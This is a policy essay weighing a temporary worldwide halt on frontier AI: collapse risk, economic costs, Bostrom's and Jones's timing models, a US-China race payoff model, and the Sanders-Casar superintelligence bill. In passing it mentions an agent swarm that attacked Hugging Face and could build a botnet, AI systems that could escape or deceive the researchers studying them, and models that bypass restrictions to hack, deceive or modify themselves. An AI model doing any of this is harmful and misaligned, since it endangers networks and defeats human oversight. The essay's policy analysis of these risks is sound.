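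The largest data centres are as visible as the old uranium plants. As training became cheaper, the sites needed to break a limit would shrink until they were as easy to hide as a biological laboratory. A shutdown might therefore be as easy to verify as the nuclear treaty at first, but eventually become as hard to verify as the biological one.

Profit would be the biggest obstacle to a lasting ban on AI. A cloned baby would earn its maker very little, whereas a better model could earn billions. A company could not sell a forbidden model openly, but it could secretly use one for trading or research, and a government could use one for hacking or weapons design. Even without profit, countries would be tempted to develop AI because each would fear that a rival was doing so. Leaders might resist that temptation if they believed that a forbidden model could kill them too. Soviet scientists knew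 that their weapons could kill Soviet citizens, but they expected to be able to control the weapons.

None of these bans required the strongest countries to give up their most valuable technology. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five leading powers keep their weapons, and the United States had ended its biological weapons programme before it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. A shutdown would require the two leaders in AI to stop first, so these precedents probably make a long halt look easier than it would be.

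### Ending too soon or never ending

Denkenberger, who ran the poll in *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, worried that a pause could become permanent, and also that the world might get only one chance to pause.

Early collapse is the more likely failure. An agreement with a 5% chance of collapsing in any given year would have an 86% chance of surviving three years but only a 21% chance of surviving thirty. Even at 2% a year, its chance of surviving thirty years would be only 55%. A war over Taiwan, a new president or a discovery that one side had cheated could end it. One supporter of gradual development reports that such agreements often broke down in war games run by their group.

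A failed halt could make the next one harder. Companies and governments would have learned how to hide chips, and might stockpile them in case the limits returned. If no disaster had happened, voters might conclude that the warnings were false, even if the halt had prevented a disaster.

Nuclear testing is a useful precedent. In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a permanent ban. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and within two months it exploded the largest bomb in history. People who worry about overhang would expect roughly this, since weapons designers had kept working during the pause. But in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, the three countries banned all tests except those underground. They could try again because the first failure was survivable, but there would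 be no second chance if a sudden jump after an AI halt produced a system that nobody could control.

A halt could become permanent without anyone choosing that. Officials would be blamed if they lifted the limits and a disaster followed, but not for medical discoveries that the limits prevented. After thirty years, the companies with the strongest reason to demand an end to the halt might no longer exist. The MIRI draft would add to the danger by letting the United States and China each veto changes to the limits. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty shows how a temporary rule can become permanent. Its original term was 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

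That decision suited most countries because few wanted nuclear weapons. Many would want more capable AI, and more efficient algorithms would make it easier each year for them to leave the agreement. A permanent halt therefore seems unlikely unless AI stays as unattractive as human cloning or governments become willing to keep people under very close surveillance indefinitely. A halt that lasted ten or twenty years longer than necessary is easier to imagine.

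Guarding against a shutdown ending too early tends to make it more likely to become permanent, and vice versa. An agreement that expired every five years unless renewed could not easily become permanent, but either country could end it by refusing to renew. An agreement that continued until both countries agreed to lift it would be harder to end early, but also harder to end at all. A reasonable compromise would keep the limits in force by default, require a public review of the evidence every few years, and allow governments to raise the limits in small steps. Before the halt began, while the companies that would want it to end still had some influence, governments would have to agree on what evidence would justify each step.

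## What would a shutdown cost, and when would the delay be worth it?

Even a shutdown that ended at exactly the right moment would do serious harm. People would wait years longer for the medicines and higher incomes that better AI might bring. Companies that borrowed to build data centres would lose much of the profit they expected, and governments would gain powers they could misuse. The size of each of these harms depends partly on whether today's AI stays in use.

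| Cost | If existing AI stays in use | If governments switch AI off |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed benefits | People lose only what better models would have added | People also lose what today's models already do for them |
| Losses in the present economy | Data centres keep earning money, but less than investors expected | Data centres earn almost nothing from AI while their owners still owe rent and interest |
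| Political costs | Inspectors have to check how people use the permitted models, whose owners face fewer new rivals | Inspectors can simply cut the power at large sites, but police may have to search homes for open-weight models |

### Benefits that arrive late

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, opposes a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and a central objection is that it would delay AI's benefits. According to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and reviews in place. In *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), ITIF replied that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs, raise productivity and lower costs for American families.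 It called AI's benefits "already tangible" and many of the most dire risks speculative.

ITIF's objection compares the benefits of today's AI with the risks of future AI. A shutdown that left existing models in service would preserve most of the tangible benefits. Like the risks, the breakthroughs it would delay are predictions, and ITIF does not quantify them. But the objection is stronger against this bill, which also bans deployment and defines superintelligence to include systems that someone could easily modify to match human performance across a broad range of tasks. A regulator might decide that some current models already qualify. ITIF also warns that China would not stop, which is an objection to a national ban more than to a worldwide one.

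Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If Amodei is right, a ten-year halt would leave many millions of families in the same position. Researchers could still use existing models to look for drugs, and the MIRI draft allows exceptions for medical technology, but neither would help much if the cures depended on far more capable general systems. The halt would cause fewer deaths if the main thing slowing medicine down is clinical trials rather than a shortage of ideas.

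The cost in lost growth could also be large. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones considers the possibility that AI raises economic growth from 2% a year to 10%, a figure he set high to give AI the benefit of the doubt. Average consumption in the United States is about $40,000 a person. After ten years it would be about $49,000 at 2% growth and $109,000 at 10%. A ten-year halt would delay the extra gains by ten years, since fast growth could begin once the halt ended, but people who died in the meantime would miss them.

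### What investors and workers would lose

The AI industry has borrowed heavily on the expectation of growth. In November 2026 the Bank of England estimated that hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, would issue more than $305 billion of debt that year (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). That is about 8% of all bonds that financially sound companies issue (Dow Jones, *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat*, 2026).

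The Bank put these companies' total potential exposure at slightly more than $4 trillion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) explains that this includes leases, purchase commitments and guarantees as well as debt. The companies would get buildings and chips for much of the money, so the figure is not a forecast of losses. But a shutdown would immediately lower the revenue people expect from AI. Bloomberg's *AI firms' $4 trillion exposure amplifies global market risks* (2026) reports the Bank's warning that lower revenue expectations could put these arrangements under strain.

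Share prices would fall first, which would make shareholders poorer but would not in itself reduce output. A company whose shares halve in value still has data centres and engineers that can do as much work as before. In one week of November 2026, companies in the Nasdaq Composite index lost more than $4 trillion of market value (separate from the $4 trillion exposure above). According to World Journal's *英國央行：AI舉債暴增 金融風險升溫*, prices then partly recovered and the Bank of England saw no major effect on wider financial markets.

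Output falls when the losses change what people do. Builders stop work on data centres, households that feel poorer spend less, and lenders who have lost money refuse loans to businesses that have nothing to do with AI. In July 2026 the Bank of England found that a hypothetical crash in AI shares could reduce British GDP by as much as 2.2 percentage points, according to LBC's *Rapid AI advances increasing financial stability risks, Bank of England warns* (2026). That would be a painful recession, and a shutdown might do more damage than an ordinary crash because investors could not hope for a quick recovery.

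A shutdown would also affect governments. The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns* reports that investors expect economies to grow partly because of AI, so disappointment could spread to the market for government debt. However, World Journal notes that AI companies' borrowing may be large enough to push up interest rates around the world. Without it, mortgages and loans to other businesses could become cheaper. This benefit may be small, since the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) found little evidence in July that AI was crowding out other borrowers.

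Some of these losses may happen anyway. The Bank already considers AI share prices stretched, and if they were going to crash in 2028, a shutdown in 2027 would mostly bring the crash forward. The immediate losses are also easier to limit than the delay to benefits. Governments could let companies finish the data centres they had begun and use them to serve customers, and central banks could lend to solvent firms in trouble, but neither measure would speed up a cure that depends on a better model.

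### Surveillance and concentrated power

Enforcing a long shutdown would mean tracking chips, watching researchers and perhaps reading what people ask permitted models. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that a pause could backfire in many ways, including by creating a strong control apparatus that pushes the world towards totalitarianism. A national moratorium might exempt the armed forces, moving AI work into secret programmes and making it easier for someone to use AI in a coup. A worldwide agreement with good inspections could avoid that exemption, but Bostrom thinks it would be more likely to become permanent, because no country would be left to continue development.

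Leaving existing AI in use would create another kind of concentrated power. Under the MIRI draft, companies could keep selling older models that took far more computation to train than a newcomer could legally use. The halt would protect the few companies that own such models from new competitors for as long as it lasted. Governments could respond by regulating prices or requiring companies to license their models, which would further increase government control.

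Continuing to develop AI also has political dangers. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one participant feared that a few powerful people would align superintelligence to themselves and rule everyone else forever. A shutdown therefore has to be compared with that possibility, not with a world where power stays where it is. An inspectorate shared by two rival governments would be intrusive, but each government would have a reason to stop the other from abusing it. This would give citizens little protection if both governments wanted to spy on them.

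### A break-even test

Someone who cares mainly about human survival can compare these risks directly. In a comment under *Polls on De/Accelerating AI*, David Denkenberger suggested a way to do so. He assumed that somebody will build superintelligence eventually, so the only choice is when. The comparison needs four quantities:

- r0, the chance that superintelligence causes an existential catastrophe if people build it now
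- T, the number of years they wait
- rT, the chance of such a catastrophe if they build it after T years
- b, the background risk, which is the yearly chance of a civilisation-ending catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic

If people build now, humanity's chance of survival is 1 − r0. If they wait, humanity has to survive T years of background risk and then the arrival of superintelligence. Delay therefore pays if:

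(1 − b)^T × (1 − rT) > 1 − r0

In Denkenberger's example, AI risk is 10% now and background risk is 0.1% a year. Humanity would have a 99.0% chance of surviving a ten-year wait. Building now gives a 90% chance of survival, so waiting would improve the odds only if the chance of surviving superintelligence itself exceeded 0.900 ÷ 0.990, or 90.9%, which means AI risk would have to fall below about 9.1%. The second row of the table shows this case, and the other rows vary the two risks.

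| AI risk if built now | Background risk per year | AI risk must fall below this after 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01% | 9.9% | 9.7% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 0.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| 10% | 0.5% | 5.4% | Delay cannot pay | Delay cannot pay |
| 2% | 0.1% | 1.0% | Delay cannot pay | Delay cannot pay |
| 25% | 0.1% | 24.2% | 22.7% | 21.2% |
| 25% | 0.5% | 21.1% | 12.8% | 3.6% |

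At a background risk of 0.1% a year, even modest progress in safety research would justify a ten-year delay. If today's AI risk is 25%, very little progress would justify a fifty-year delay. But if AI risk is only 2%, waiting thirty years is more dangerous than building at once, even if researchers make AI perfectly safe in the meantime, because the background risk over thirty years comes to about 3%. At a background risk of 0.5% a year and an AI risk of 10%, no delay longer than 21 years could be worthwhile.

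The test assumes that successful superintelligence ends the background risk. Michael Dickens replied to Denkenberger that it is very unclear whether building AI would raise or lower the other risks. He guessed that widely available AI tools would make biological weapons easier to build, while a superintelligence that governed the world would make other catastrophes less likely, if it didn't kill everyone. Denkenberger expects nuclear and pandemic risks to rise before superintelligence arrives and then largely disappear.

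If superintelligence only halved the background risk, waiting would add less risk, and the thirty-year threshold in Denkenberger's example would rise from 7.3% to 8.6%. If superintelligence increased the background risk, delay would be worthwhile even if AI got no safer.

The halt itself could also add risk. Suppose enforcing it added a 0.2% chance each year of a permanent world dictatorship, which many people would count as an existential catastrophe. The yearly risk of waiting would triple to 0.3%, and AI risk would have to fall below 1.5% after thirty years. Keeping existing AI in use could also increase the risk of waiting if criminals used it to design pathogens. And rT has to include the risk that the halt collapses and companies rush ahead with the chips they have accumulated, so it could be higher than r0.

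### If only people now alive count

Under Denkenberger's test, a death from cancer during the halt makes no difference, because humanity survives. But about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year, and a successful superintelligence might have saved many of them. Bostrom asks what timing would be best for people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

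His simplest model offers a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence succeeded, medicine would keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, and they would live for another 1,400 years on average. If the chance that superintelligence kills everyone is x, building it lengthens the average life when:

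(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Besides comparing building AI now with never building it, Bostrom calculates the best length of delay, which is more relevant to a temporary shutdown. In his model, AI risk falls by a fixed proportion each year, which he calls the rate of safety progress, while people keep dying during the delay. If the risk is 20% now and falls by a tenth of its remaining level each year, the best delay is about eight months. If it starts at 50% and falls at the same rate, the best delay is a little over nine years. When safety progress is very slow, it is often better to build sooner, because waiting does little to reduce the risk.

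This model makes the best delay look too short because it assumes a constant death rate. Bostrom starts from an average of 40 remaining years of life and sets the rate at 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year. In a world of about 8.3 billion people, that would mean more than 200 million deaths in the first year, over three times the real number. Most people who will die within 40 years will not die soon. With the real death rate, which rises slowly as today's population ages, the best delay for a 20% risk is nine or ten years instead of eight months.

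The model can also support a very long halt. Suppose AI risk is 80% and falls by only 1% of its level each year, which is close to how MIRI's researchers see the problem. The best delay is then about 14 years. If people also value each future year 3% less than the one before it, the best delay is 76 years, because centuries of extra life are then worth little. It drops to 27 years if life after superintelligence would be twice as good as life now. Someone as pessimistic as MIRI could therefore favour a shutdown lasting decades without giving any weight to future generations.

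Bostrom leans towards developing AI quickly and pausing late, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study a system that is nearly ready to deploy, so he thinks a pause of months or a few years would achieve more then than earlier. That would be a bad plan if such a system could escape or deceive the people studying it, which is why MIRI wants to stop well before that point.

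Delaying superintelligence would do less harm if medicine progressed without it. If doctors expected to slow ageing by 90% within five years, a fifty-year delay would harm people now alive no more than a delay of about ten years would at present. Existing AI might help achieve this, so leaving it in use during a shutdown could reduce the harm from the delay.

The best timing also differs from person to person. An 85-year-old with heart failure has little to lose from building superintelligence soon, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for the risk to fall. Bostrom argues that a policy that prioritizes the worst off should therefore move faster. However, the 85-year-old may care more about a grandchild's survival than about a small chance of living for centuries.

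### Replies to Bostrom

Jan Kulveit raised a broader version of that last point in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. People want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and a calculation of life-years leaves those wishes out. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, objected that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a tiny chance of immortality, and that humanity would probably have died out long ago if they had.

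Bostrom answered that he does not think this view is correct on its own, but that it could be one part of a more complicated view and is worth working out separately. Another participant defended it as close to how people behave, since they are having fewer children and argue about politics almost entirely in terms of people now alive. Habryka replied that governments plan for nuclear waste over hundreds of years, and that almost any politician would be horrified if everyone became infertile, even if everyone alive lived happily until they died. Both sides have a point, since people seem to care much less about distant generations than about their own families, but they would not trade away the human future for a longer life.

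In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström concentrates on consent. He thinks most people would reject a gamble between living for a thousand years and dying in an AI catastrophe, even if the odds of dying were quite low. In his view, building superintelligence anyway because it serves their interests would be paternalism. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. The comparison with surgery is weakest here, because a patient can refuse an operation but nobody could opt out of superintelligence. Consent matters for a shutdown too, since people who are dying now have not agreed to wait thirty years for a possible cure.

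### How much risk is growth worth?

Bostrom's main models count years of life, while Jones also counts what people can buy. In Jones's first model, AI increases consumption by 10% for every year that people use it, and each year of use carries a 1% chance of ending humanity. Jones values a year of an average American's life at about $250,000, roughly six times yearly consumption. The expected loss from one more year of AI is therefore 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of a year's consumption, and the gain is 10%, so it is worth continuing.

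As people get richer, they value staying alive more relative to buying more things. They should stop developing AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the loss from continuing then equals the gain. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value to them.

If doubling someone's income halves the value of another dollar, they should continue for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If doubling it cuts the value of another dollar to a quarter, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of 4%. The annual risk matters just as much. If it were 2%, the first year would bring a loss of 12% and a gain of 10%, so nobody should start.

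In Jones's second model, people face a single risk when they adopt AI. The table shows the highest risk worth accepting. "Infinite income" means that AI immediately gives people everything money can buy.

| Effect of doubling someone's income on the value of another dollar | 10% growth | Infinite income | 10% growth and a life expectancy of 200 years instead of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to about a half | 35% | 93% | 57% |
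| Falls to a quarter | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Falls to an eighth | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, even infinite income justifies only a small risk, because people who already live comfortably gain little from more money. Longer lives justify a much larger risk, because an extra century of life doesn't lose its value in the same way. The economic case for accepting a serious risk from AI therefore depends mostly on medicine, so ITIF's claim about medical breakthroughs matters much more than its claim about costs for families.

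Jones points out that his models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk. The models also leave out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden added pauses to the model from Jones's *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), then found an error in the code. In the corrected version, from August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

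### Counting every future generation

A person who gives equal weight to everyone who might live will usually accept a long delay, because extinction would prevent all future lives, while a thirty-year delay would still allow most of them. Bostrom argued in 2003 that even very long delays can be best on this view if they make extinction less likely.

Jones's results seem to contradict this, but they are a reason to avoid a permanent ban and give little reason to avoid a temporary one. When he gives more weight to the future and assumes that AI also doubles life expectancy, the highest acceptable risk rises above 90%. But his model compares adopting AI now with never adopting it, so if AI is refused, every later generation misses out on longer lives. With a thirty-year shutdown, only people who died during it would miss out.

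On this view, the best delay follows from a rule in Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021). Each extra year of waiting exposes humanity to another year of background risk, so people should build superintelligence once waiting another year would reduce AI risk by less than that year's background risk. The table applies the rule with a background risk of 0.1% a year and compares the results with Bostrom's model. In every case, AI risk falls by a tenth of its current level each year.

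| AI risk if built now | Best delay, counting all future generations | Best delay, counting only people now alive | The same, valuing each future year 3% less |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22 years | None | None |
| 20% | 29 years | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 38 years | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 80% | 42 years | 13.8 years | 15.8 years |

In the first row, a 22-year delay would raise humanity's chance of survival from 90% to about 97%. At today's death rate, about 1.4 billion people would die during those years. Someone who counts all future generations would accept the delay, but someone who counts only people alive today might not, even though a catastrophe would kill those people too. With more accurate death rates, the delays favored under the two views would be closer, but they would still differ by a decade or more.

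All these delays depend on safety research making steady progress. If research removed only 1% of the remaining AI risk each year, the best delay in the first row would be 10 years, even counting all future generations. After a thirty-year shutdown, AI risk would have fallen from 10% to 7.4%, just above the 7.3% threshold, so humanity's chances would be slightly worse than if people had built superintelligence at the start.

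## Would the United States, China and the AI companies agree to a shutdown?

A worldwide shutdown would need both the United States and China, and neither is likely to join just because a delay would be good for humanity. Each government, like each AI company, has to guess what its rivals will do. The most common objection to any halt is that whoever stops will lose to someone who doesn't. A small numerical example shows when this argument holds.

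### The race in numbers

Suppose, using invented numbers, that winning the race to superintelligence is worth 1 to a country, a halt by both countries is worth 0.7, and a catastrophe is worth 0. The halt is worth less than winning because it delays the benefits of AI and neither country gets ahead.

Let p be the chance that racing ends in catastrophe. A country that would otherwise be certain to win can expect:

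(1 − p) × 1

This is more than 0.7 only while p is below 30%. Above 30%, even a country that was certain to win would be better off with a joint halt, so both countries should prefer one. The threshold depends on how much they value the halt. If it were worth 0.9, they should prefer to stop at any risk above 10%.

But even a country that prefers a joint halt could be worse off if it stopped first. Suppose that losing the race is worth 0.2, and that each country has an even chance of winning if both race. The table shows what one of them, the home country, can expect.

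| What the countries do | Value to the home country if the risk is 10% | If the risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Both halt | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Home country races, rival halts | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Both race | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Home country halts, rival races | 0.18 | 0.12 |

At a 10% risk, each country does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.54 each, instead of the 0.70 each would get if neither raced. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement not to race would help both countries, but each would gain by breaking it, so the agreement would need inspectors who could catch cheating and penalties large enough to deter it.

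At a 40% risk, neither country would gain by cheating on a partner that kept its word. But each would still need to trust the other, because a country that halts while its rival secretly races gets the worst result. With these numbers, a country should halt only if it thinks its rival is more than 71% likely to halt too. If the risk were 70%, that threshold would fall to 23%. So the more dangerous both governments think AI is, the less they need to trust each other and the less reliable verification has to be.

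Halting alone ranks last in both columns. If the rival is going to race anyway, a country that stops gives up its chance of winning, and its people may still die in the catastrophe. So an argument that justifies a worldwide halt may not justify one country halting alone.

The example may make halting alone look somewhat worse than it is. It assumes that losing is terrible and that one country racing is as dangerous as two, although a country with no competitor might take more care. If losing were worth 0.8 and halting alone cut the risk from 40% to 20%, halting alone would be worth 0.64 and racing 0.54. But few officials in Washington or Beijing would value losing that highly.

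### Washington and Beijing

President Trump describes AI as a race that the United States is winning. At the UN General Assembly in September 2026, he repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). He added that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot" and would stay ahead.

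A large lead makes a joint halt less attractive to the leader. If the United States had an 80% chance of winning, a race would be worth 0.84 to it before allowing for catastrophe, and it should prefer racing to a joint halt if the risk of catastrophe were below about 17%. For China, with a 20% chance, the race would be worth only 0.36, so it should prefer a joint halt at any level of risk. However, China might value a halt at much less than 0.7 if existing models stayed in use, because American companies would then have the better ones for decades.

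China's government has spoken more favourably than Trump about international rules. In November 2024 President Xi Jinping agreed with President Biden that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and in July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. But cooperating on rules is a much smaller commitment than halting AI, and China's domestic policy favours rapid adoption. A State Council plan of August 2025, called "AI Plus", aims for more than 70% take-up of AI agents and intelligent devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Those targets would make an agent ban even harder for the government to accept than a limit on training.

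Xi made a state visit to Washington in the same week as Trump's UN speech. Senator Bernie Sanders urged Trump to negotiate limits on AI with Xi, including a ban on superintelligence. Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, asked only for an agreement on basic inspections and safety standards.

The visit produced an even smaller step. Amodei credits the White House with moving to set up a hotline on which the two countries can report AI incidents, and to encourage further cooperation. MIRI's researchers had recommended a hotline as one of several early measures, and it would be useful if agents escaped from a laboratory and attacked computers in the other country. But neither government could use it to check what the other is training, so it would do little to assure them that both were keeping to a joint halt.

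### The White House accord

A week after the UN speech, on 29 September, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Elon Musk for xAI, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* lists four measures that each company agreed to adopt:

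- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during training and after release
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the first measure includes making sure that models do not break into computer systems in unintended ways. This seems to be a response to the attack on Hugging Face. But the commitments are voluntary, and the accord does not limit how fast companies may train better models. It has no penalties and does not specify who selects the auditors or what standard they apply. Trump called it "morally binding" and asked for "tremendous self-regulation". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes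 the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

The accord does say that turning the measures into law might make sense, so it could become a first draft of regulation. Other federal measures have also been voluntary. In June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a process for developers to share models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

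On the day of the accord, Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows, and gave officials 60 days to propose a definition. The administration's term now covers spam filters and chatbots, so a proposal to ban superintelligence could be mistaken for a proposal to ban all AI.

### Why the companies prefer pacing

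The heads of the leading AI companies want more government oversight than Trump does, but they don't want to stop. That includes Amodei, even though he warned in September that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

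In his November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for rejecting a shutdown: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The third reason matters most in the payoff example, because Amodei denies that p is fixed. If careful development could bring p down to 5%, winning carefully would be worth 0.95, far more than a joint halt. If p stayed at 40% however careful the company was, the same reasoning would favour the halt. His case for pacing therefore depends on a technical judgement about alignment that MIRI's researchers think is wrong.

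His plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, as Anthropic has begun to do. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they could verify compliance.

The second step needs government help for legal as well as practical reasons. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and an agreement among AI companies to delay their next models could look like a violation. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. Companies that wanted to stop together might therefore need the US government's permission.

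In the third step, Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China while keeping its export controls on chips. The controls help preserve the American lead, and the bigger that lead is, the longer American companies can slow down without losing it. But the controls could also make coordination harder, because they give Beijing a reason to suspect that talk of safety is a way to keep China behind.

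By November he had added an outline for legislation. It would require risk assessments, testing, auditing and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and control the pace of frontier AI development as a whole. On 30 November, OpenAI proposed its own speed limit. Both proposals assume that development continues, so neither company is proposing a shutdown. The companies also have to decide what to measure, since pretraining loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning.

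Critics doubt that companies will keep such commitments. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, notes that Anthropic said in 2023 it would pause scaling or delay releases if its models outpaced its safeguards, and that Meta and OpenAI said in 2025 they would stop development in similar circumstances. Sanders's office says none of them has taken meaningful steps to back up these words. This is slightly unfair to OpenAI, which did interrupt the training of Astra, though for little more than two weeks. A bigger problem with these promises is that each company decides whether its own condition has been met, knowing that its competitors are still working.

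The "Pacing the Frontier" petition of July 2026 was partly an attempt to escape that position. The employees who signed it asked for tools that would let companies and countries slow down together. Such tools are useful at almost any value of p. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the petition, which suggests that it committed them to little.

Some employees have gone further and backed a legal ban. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and says "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software for Google DeepMind, thinks the present course will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. Scholz was not speaking for the company, and no leading developer has adopted that position.

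### What the Sanders-Casar bill would do

These employees support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September 2026 and introduced on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The bill contains a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a new licensing system.

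The permanent ban covers AI that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and AI that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). Under the sponsors' first summary, AI only had to match people across a broad range of tasks to be banned. On the day they published that summary, OpenAI released Astra, which Brockman said could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If he was right, Astra might already have been illegal under the first wording, though the later wording makes that less likely.

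A second, much broader prohibition covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", which the bill defines as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), a hostile article that quotes the text, says that the bill lists six such characteristics and that any one is enough for the ban to apply. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others include bypassing restrictions to hack into computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

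Reason argues that this would outlaw AI that people already use, and the sponsors' statements support that. When they introduced the bill, they said that today's models can get round restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Deception is an even broader test, because almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if a user asks for one. Casar says the bill would not pause all AI, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* also expects that many existing chatbots could stay. A regulator could read the list narrowly enough to make that true, but a literal reading would take the leading models out of service. That would be closer to switching AI off than what most written shutdown proposals call for.

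Because the ban covers possession, a hobbyist with a capable open-weight model on a home computer would own a prohibited system if the model had one of the six characteristics, even if the hobbyist never used that characteristic.

The pause would apply to systems whose training takes 10²⁵ operations or more. That is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft and a little below common estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. A thousand H100 chips would need about four months to perform that many operations at the speed assumed earlier. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get approval before releasing a model to the public.

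This exit condition gives the pause no fixed length. New agencies can take years to fill their posts. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, but the Senate did not confirm a director until July 2013. A president who supported the pause could prolong it by leaving posts empty, and one who opposed it could shorten it by quickly appointing people who would write loose rules. The pause would end once a regulator was ready, even if no one had solved alignment. It could be over in a year, while the ban on superintelligence would continue until Congress repealed it.

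The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperable. Company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies could lose their charters and forfeit the intellectual property and other assets involved. The sponsors' press release, which Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency* reprints, compares the prison terms with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prosecutors would have to prove only that a person ignored a serious risk of building a prohibited system, not that they meant to build one. That may be easy when nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

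The bill does not ban AI agents as such. An agent that books trips using a small model would remain legal. If its developer switched to a model that could automate AI research, the agent would become illegal, but so would a chatbot built on that model. The precursor rule would still remove many of the most capable agents, because agents are much better than chatbots at hacking and research.

### Stopping at home first

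Casar objects to voluntary commitments on the grounds that no other industry gets to set rules according to its own tolerance for risk. This objection applies to pacing as well as to the White House accord. A company that paces itself decides how much danger to impose on people who never agreed to it, and it earns more if it allows too much. Embedded evaluators could reveal that a company had broken its promises, but they could not enforce those promises without a law. Amodei seems to accept at least part of this argument, since he now asks for legislation.

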